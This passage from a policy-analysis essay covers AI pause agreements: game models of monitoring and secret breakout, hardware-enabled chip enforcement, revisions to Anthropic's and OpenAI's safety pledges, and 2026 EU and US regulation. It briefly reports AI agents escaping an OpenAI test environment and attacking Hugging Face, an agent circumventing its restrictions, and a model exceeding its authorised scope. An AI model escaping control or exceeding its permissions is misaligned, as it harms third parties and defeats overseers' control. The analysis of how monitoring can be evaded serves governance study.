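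A fixed end date can protect the last part of a pause, because a late breach is pointless if the other country restarts before the cheating country can catch up. In the baseline, a pause of up to about 26 months would be protected throughout, because after month 18.9 a cheating country would need longer to catch up than the pause had left to run. Gan's example, a 36-month pause, has a dangerous stretch from month 18.9 to month 31.8. At half the monitoring cost, cooperation can be supported until the end of that stretch.

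### Whether Plan A would pass the test

Plan A's pause lasts five years, so it would fail by a wide margin if Gan's baseline were right. But a cheat has more computing power in Gan's model than it would under Plan A. Gan's follower secretly runs its normal research programme, and its computing power keeps growing. Under Plan A, new chips go to audited data centres, so a hidden project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed.

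Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader illustrates how much growth in hidden computing power can matter. Suppose the follower is six months behind and its hidden project has 1.5% of the computing power that the leader uses for research. If the hidden computing power doubles every six months, a project that begins at the start of the pause catches up in about 21 months, but one that begins two years later needs only eight. If it cannot grow, the project needs about 41 months whenever it begins. Controlling new chips may therefore do more to keep a long pause stable than finding the last few old ones.

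Better algorithms could leave less time to answer a secret breach by making the same hidden chips more productive. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement raised an extreme case while discussing a stricter version of the plan. If both governments knew of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, the commenter suggested, each could use it without the other knowing.

A breakout may also achieve less than the model implies. Gan treats being overtaken as a loss in itself, but in the baseline the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6, even if a follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower falls behind again because it loses the benefit of diffusion once it is in front, and its own research is much slower. So the breach benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead for something, such as military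 pressure.

The payoffs are the weakest part of the model. Gan writes that the values for survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the dates change drastically with the level of risk. Under the scenario's estimates, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause has a 2.3% chance. The threat to restart then isn't credible until safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

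Inspectors' findings are always true in the game, but real inspectors make mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false alarm restarts the race, whatever the accused country has done. This doesn't make cheating more tempting, because the false alarm hurts a cheat too. But it reduces the gain from cooperation by 10%, which raises the critical window to 7.66 months and makes the last date earlier, at about month 16.

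The game also covers only one round of decisions. If the countries expected to renew the agreement many times, they might have more reason to keep it, as in the repeated game. The paper is a single-author preprint. The author used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all of the output. The most reliable result is probably that the response window shrinks if a cheat's computing power grows, while the specific lengths in months are illustrations.

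### When inspections reveal too much

In Gan's model, monitoring costs only resources. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats that cost as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race and focuses on what inspectors learn. An inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable. But if it reveals too much, the monitoring state gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, so the other state will refuse to be monitored. As in Gan's model, monitoring has a minimum and a maximum level, and no agreement is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum, but here the maximum depends on secrets instead of money.

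Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing beyond whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a breach would leave both states where they would have been without a deal, so they would risk nothing by trying one. Similarly, the critical window in Gan's model shrinks towards zero as monitoring becomes free. The response window is a problem because monitoring costs money or reveals secrets.

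A real agreement has to stay within both limits. If leaked secrets harmed each country as much as the inspections cost, monitoring would in effect cost twice as much as in Gan's baseline, and no agreement could start. This calculation probably understates the difficulty, because the leak would also make a race more attractive to whichever country learned more.

This problem contributed to the Iraq war in 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it expected the United States to use the information in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without them. The great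 powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off is probably not rare, though they don't claim that it explains every failure.

AI falls between the easy and difficult cases for verification. A large data centre is hard to hide, like a warship, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are training a banned model or serving customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states want to limit military uses of a technology without losing valuable civilian ones. An inspector could look inside the data centre to check how the chips are being used, but might also see trade secrets or military work. This trade-off should be milder at sites that do only commercial work, which is a reason to keep military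 projects out of the data centres that inspectors will visit.

Openness could also shorten the response window. Plan A would make research transparent, which should make a breach easier to notice but may also help the follower learn from the leader. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, so faster diffusion would shorten it. A plan that relies on open research has to gain more time from earlier detection than it loses to faster diffusion.

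Even without an agreement, countries would need to see what their rivals are doing. Some strategists expect countries to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage advanced AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that such a standoff would be stable only if countries could see each other's projects clearly and could actually sabotage them.

### Building the rules into the chips

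So far, monitoring has only revealed breaches, leaving the other country to respond in time. *Part III* of a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips that would each have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could produce trustworthy evidence of what the chip had done, and could also stop it from breaking agreed rules.

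If the chips only provide evidence, they make monitoring better and perhaps cheaper. They might also ease the trade-off between monitoring and security, because an inspector could confirm that a chip had followed a rule without seeing everything it had computed. The other country would still need to respond in time.

Enforcement changes the incentives more. Suppose the chips stop nine out of ten secret advances and report each attempt, after which the other country restarts. With Gan's payoffs, cheating is then worth 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.22, far below the 2.5 from cooperation. The chance of a successful breakout falls from 68% to 10%, and the length of the window hardly matters. Enforcement works best when the other side also learns about the attempt. If the chips blocked attempts without reporting them, a country whose attempt failed would still receive the 2.5 from cooperation. Cheating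 would then be worth 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.57, slightly more than cooperating.

If rules are built into chips, it matters who can change them. A country would be reluctant to run its economy on chips that a rival could switch off, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict another's chips. They consider requiring several parties to approve each update, with a baseline set of rules applying by default if the parties could not agree. The guarantees would also cover only chips that have the rules built in. Aarne and Petrie expect some older or unregistered chips to remain outside the system, though probably too few to prevent it from governing the most powerful models.

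In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie still described these guarantees as a proposed technology. Security processors and tamper-resistant cases already exist, but mostly for commercial purposes, and they are unlikely to withstand a determined government. Countries would also worry about hidden weaknesses in each other's designs. Some people have speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the hardware together, or each could supply its own security processor and let the chip run only when the two agreed. Aarne and Petrie think that duplicating parts might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost, which they consider bearable.

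The countries would then have to oversee production. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. That is well above the 32% chance of detection that deters cheating in Gan's baseline, but the comparison holds only if the test recognises a compromised device and the other side hears about it in time to act.

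Plan A's monitoring equipment isn't ready either, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years to prepare. One proposal in the notes on further work for *Plan A* is to retrofit data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them, and parts of this are already in progress. The window in Gan's model is longest on the first day of a pause, so governments that waited until then to develop the equipment would spend the safest part of the pause without it.

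## How AI companies have revised their safety pledges

Since companies can usually rewrite their own safety pledges, the earlier models predict that pledges will follow the company's interests, and that the pressure to revise a pledge will grow as the time to keep it approaches. Companies have now publicly revised several important pledges, and much of what they did fits this prediction. But in 2026 two of them also held back training runs and releases, somewhat to their own disadvantage, without a binding agreement between them.

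### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 organisations signed the same promises at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds.

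Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The signatories agreed that their approaches to the commitments, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve with the science, as long as they published updates with their reasons. Those paragraphs include the promise not to develop or deploy, in paragraph IV, so on a plain reading a company could revise even that promise if it publicly explained why.

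At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that evaluations were meaningless unless regulators could block a release.

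The Seoul text combines two problems. Publishing a framework is mostly a coordination problem, since it takes little effort and companies benefit from a common format. Companies did publish them, and GovAI counts 11 that have adopted frameworks similar to the one Anthropic introduced in 2023. The Seoul text may not explain much of this, though, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs before the summit, within a few months of Anthropic's. The promise not to deploy is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and outsiders can't easily test it because each company judges whether its own model has reached the threshold.

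### How Anthropic's pause became optional

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was worded more softly than its reputation suggests. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. In October 2024, according to GovAI, Anthropic used a footnote to broaden the exception for extreme emergencies. Under the revised policy, if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate.

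Smaller revisions followed as the obligations came closer to taking effect. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it hadn't designed some tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and changed the policy to allow more flexibility. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders.

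The timing of version 3.0 is even more suggestive. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but added that it was getting harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had also published a report on the model's sabotage risks on 10 February, though it did not think the policy required one.

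| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training and release, unless the exception about other developers applies | No commitment to pause |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues the goals in its published roadmap |
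| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological weapons risk, and more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. One was a level of security against the most capable states that the research organisation RAND describes as currently impossible. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

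Critics mostly accepted that the constraints were real and objected to what Anthropic gave up. GovAI thought a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk will not get the same reaction. Anthropic had also let people believe the pledge was more binding than it was. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, after changing some requirements when they became inconvenient. But GovAI had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and on balance preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep.

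At least three explanations fit. Anthropic's own is a collective action problem, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Time inconsistency also fits, because other companies and legislators had already drawn on the framework, and dropping the pause commitment did not undo that. Or Anthropic may have learned that its tests didn't work as it had hoped. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because a pledge about dangerous models starts to constrain a company when its models get close to the thresholds, which is also when the test results become ambiguous.

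The new conditions give some support to Anthropic's account. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If everyone knew exactly what rivals were doing, the two policies might lead to the same safeguards. But Anthropic previously had to invoke an exception publicly to relax its safeguards, and it can now keep weaker ones by doing nothing. A company that only wanted to escape its pledge could also write the same condition if it expected rivals never to meet it.

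Later revisions have moved in different directions. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The same month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviews make problems harder to hide, but the trust did not gain a veto over the policy.

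### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI called its first framework, published in December 2023, a living document. On 15 April 2025 it added an explicit condition about competitors. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to

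- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but there is a case for it in game theory. A company gains less by relaxing its safeguards first if it expects its rivals to follow immediately. Han and colleagues' successful signatories used a similar strategy, behaving safely only towards other signatories. A rival's release is also public, so OpenAI would notice it quickly, though it may be hard to judge from outside whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

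Like the penance in the repeated game, though, the response would make AI less safe, and the last condition doesn't prevent safeguards from falling a long way over time. Suppose you could score safeguards out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41. If a newcomer then released one at 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. The developer with the weakest safeguards on a dangerous model would in effect set the standard for OpenAI and anyone else with the same clause.

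The condition about overall risk might stop this, but each company would apply it only to its own decision. If five companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster and each considers that too little to matter, together they add about five points. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it met the condition. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

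Anthropic's version 3.0 contains roughly the opposite clause. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is comparable. Whether this clause spreads good practice more than the other lets bad practice spread depends on what the other developers do, which neither company can control.

### Three rivals agree to slow down

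In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

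1. Frontier companies give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that the team can check whether they follow their safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

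Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a great idea and said his company would follow suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back what they released, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A rule that only delays releases would do little about the risk of an accident inside a company, which prompted Amodei's essay.

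One reading of this sudden agreement is that the July incident frightened the companies enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Another is that Altman and Musk lost nothing by making their statements. Karpf (2026) suggests a third in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown tends to preserve the current order, which benefits the leader most. These readings are compatible, and September's statements fit all three.

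Evaluators could help to tell them apart by making breaches easier to see, much as inspectors would in Gan's model. A company would then find it harder to keep a promise on paper while quietly ignoring it. But evaluators can check only the promises a company has made, and the company may still rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient.

### A White House document without penalties

On 29 September the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, together with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page document with President Trump, known both as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists its four points. Each company should have internal controls over its models' abilities and behaviour, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent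 outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. Trump called the document "morally binding".

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might be able to punish a company for breaking a voluntary commitment it made in public. Cato favors this approach because companies can still choose their auditors and methods. If something goes wrong, an audit could also help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

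In the White House document, the companies wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers of controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies used "will" only once, when they promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The committee could accept only agreements that were effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the negotiator thinks the document leaves others to create those conditions.

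The FTC argument probably works better for other statements. If a company says that outside evaluators can publish their findings without its approval, and then blocks a report, the FTC would have a specific claim to test. A statement that the company believes in robust controls would be much harder to test. Enforcement could also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises, if they expect the FTC to punish broken ones. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it, as Anthropic did with the pause, may not have deceived anyone.

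Cato itself lists large gaps in the document, which does not define "robust" controls or say whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. It also does not specify penalties, which could be fines or an effective ban, for instance through export controls. Cato worries that this gives the executive wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. A new frontier developer that never signed would also have no clear duty unless courts treated the commitments as the industry's standard of care.

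By the earlier tests, the document helps most with coordination. Regular meetings can help companies that already want common standards agree on them. The text changes little for a company that would gain by cutting corners, because it adds no penalty and lets the company pick the auditors who judge its compliance. The signatories may also have hoped to head off stricter laws, which would have given them a reason to sign whether or not they meant to comply.

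### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic began to carry out its evaluator pledge within five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

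Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needed approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. This is a commercial version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. OpenAI's pledge is harder to assess, because negotiating over publication rights is not the same as giving reviewers access.

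Six evaluators may be too few to assess Anthropic's AI risks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the paperwork. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners, but a company that invited METR in voluntarily could presumably end the arrangement, though people would notice.

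### Restraint without a binding agreement

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed its broader development and halted work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Axios reported in August that the pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks. In September OpenAI paused again after an agent got around its restrictions. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work.

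Anthropic followed in the autumn with several unilateral steps, which Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. If the improvements aren't good enough by then, it plans to wait longer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continued.

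These decisions are evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma model. They could also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. At least one rival kept going. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site.

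One possible reason the companies held back is that they bear more of the risk themselves than was assumed in the table of payoffs, since an agent that escapes can expose its developer to lawsuits and drive away customers. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without caring about anyone else's safety. Or the delays may have been short enough to tolerate. In Gan's model, a leader can pause alone for as long as its follower needs to catch up, and a six-week delay could be well within that time.

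OpenAI may have held back partly to comply with its own safety pledges, even though no outsider could enforce them. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any system with "Critical" capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, Reuters reported.

Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic's delay. Its shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the essay contained other news about the company, but it is at least consistent with Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which recruits, customers and the press reward careful companies and so push others to copy them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier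 Essay* (thezvi) objects that a company has to race for capabilities in order to lead such a race, which pulls its rivals into both races.

Anthropic's written pledge was a poor guide to its conduct. The company did not announce a pause of this kind while its policy called for one, but it delayed a major training run by six weeks nine months after dropping the requirement. In Patell and Guest's terms, the delay is a sunk cost. Rivals can infer something about Anthropic's current priorities from it, but it does not commit the company to those priorities next year. If Anthropic starts training in January with the same weaknesses, it will disappoint people without breaking any rule.

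Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help with research on more capable successors, with an exemption for safety work. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. So Anthropic accepts at most about a quarter of the delay that it would accept if its rivals were bound too. A collective action problem would explain this difference, but a short wait would also be a sensible first trial of an untested rule.

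Some politicians want much more. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and promotes a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The repeated game suggests a remedy in which each company promises to slow down as long as the others do, but such a deal could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output.

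Whether a pacing agreement is legal depends largely on which of two tests the court applies. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and "naked" restrictions on output, without examining their effects. Holland & Knight thinks that probably no safety argument, however compelling, could save a pacing agreement that fell into this group. Otherwise the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to slow down together is therefore much riskier than a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection.

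This leaves companies with weaker options. Each can delay its own models, invite evaluators or announce how it will respond to others' actions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their frameworks. Holland & Knight notes that a company can use embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors. But none of these options gives a company the assurance that a mutual promise would. The penalties in Han and colleagues' model would also be hard to arrange, because a contract that punishes a rival for developing AI too quickly is itself an agreement between competitors.

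Amodei acknowledges the obstacle and suggests government mediation or waivers of the antitrust rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules behind such a waiver. Gomez has a self-interest in objecting, but theory also supports his worry, since Baron and Bowen's coalitions can last a long time while the excluded party gets nothing. Limits on progress that make AI safer could also protect the current leaders from a newcomer, and a court or regulator would struggle to tell which purpose came first.

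Antitrust law can also give companies an excuse for not slowing down. A company that would never slow down can say it would if the law allowed, and outsiders can't easily check. Altman partly gave up this excuse in September when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed AI safety.

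## How governments have revised AI rules and international statements

Antitrust law may stop companies from agreeing to slow down, but a government can order all of them to meet the same standard. Government rules should also last longer than company pledges, because repealing a law usually takes more people than rewriting a company policy. So far, how hard the rules are to change has depended greatly on the kind of rule. The European Union needed majorities in two institutions to postpone part of its AI law, whereas an American president cancelled his predecessor's main AI policy with a signature. Governments have been freest to change their joint statements, since they write a new one at each summit.

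### What Europe delayed and what it added

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The most extensive ones apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for decisions such as hiring (listed in Annex III) and safety components in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties. The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

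| Provision | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Duties start 2 August 2026 | Duties start 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | Duties start 2 August 2027 | Duties start 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
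| AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | Starts 2 August 2026 | No change |

The lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. This resembles the flood-plain problem. A company that expected a delay had little reason to prepare on time, and once enough companies and governments were unprepared, keeping the date looked too expensive. The new dates may have the same problem because the lawmakers could postpone the duties again, even though they told the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time.

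Part of the delay is also permanent, because most systems on the market before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same model. A hiring system that goes on sale in early 2027 can therefore avoid the high-risk rules for years, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from the start. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

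The new bans cover systems designed to make the prohibited material. They also cover systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A company may still develop a model that is capable of making such images.

The Omnibus did not delay the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are the most important part of the Act for frontier developers. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective action (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous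 AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

Weak enforcement can change a law's effect even if its text stays the same. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found that the staff and budget planned for the Commission's AI Office looked inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

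### Why the Omnibus did not get stuck

The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, had to vote in favour. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, an abstention counts as a vote against and blocking a law takes at least four states, so no single government could veto the change.

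Talks between EU countries and lawmakers collapsed on 28 April after 12 hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The two sides reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports, and completed the law only days before the deadline.

Even supporters of the high-risk duties had reason to want the talks to succeed, because without an agreement the duties would have begun before the standards were ready. Dziuda and Loeper's gridlock model might have suggested a worse outcome, since in that model the party that prefers the existing rule can keep it by refusing to agree.

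Supporters of strict rules also give up less by voting for a delay than by voting for a repeal, because the duties will still start in December 2027 unless both institutions agree to change the date again.

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the failure to agree in April to Annex I, the list of products that EU safety laws already cover. The final text takes machinery out of most of the AI Act and leaves it to a separate machinery law. Negotiators may have fought over this change because, unlike the delay, it has no end date, so the side that conceded it cannot expect to get the old rule back automatically.

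The negotiators could also trade one provision for another, which the gridlock model leaves out. Both lead negotiators could present the same law as a success. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, one celebrated "pressing the pause button", and the other stressed that Parliament had fought for the ban on "nudification" apps.

The Omnibus rules out the extreme prediction that nothing will ever change. But one successful revision is otherwise weak evidence against the model, because even parties that often block each other sometimes agree.

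A second delay might also be harder to pass. In March 2026, Parliament approved its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It passed the final text in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. In *AI Omnibus*, Szczepanski (2026) sees growing political divisions behind the comfortable majority, especially among French members. The law would still have passed by 192 votes if all the abstainers had voted no.

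### Whether AI rules only loosen

Critics can fairly say that the Omnibus loosened the rules, but it also raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The guide argues that the law did not roll back anything already in force. That is slightly overstated, because the duty to ensure AI literacy had applied since February 2025 and is now weaker.

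The pattern looks more like politics than a steady weakening of the rules. The lawmakers relaxed duties that would have cost many companies money, and tightened the rules on a practice that almost no company wants to defend in public. We can't infer from this what they would do about a limit on frontier models that would impose large costs on a few powerful companies and spread the benefits over everyone else.

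The Act can also become stricter without a new law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can raise or lower this threshold. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless either institution opposes the renewal. These defaults favour revision, which makes the threshold less likely than a fixed one to become outdated through inaction.

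Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found similar delegations in two American texts, a 2023 executive order and a California bill. Most of the treaty proposals they reviewed also rely on a compute threshold, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One proposal would require member states to meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. States that had to agree on each revision would probably struggle to keep that pace, so a treaty with a compute threshold would need a body with the power to change the threshold.

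### One signature in Washington and several state laws

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Secretary could revise this threshold as technology changed, but that did not prevent a later president from revoking the order. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

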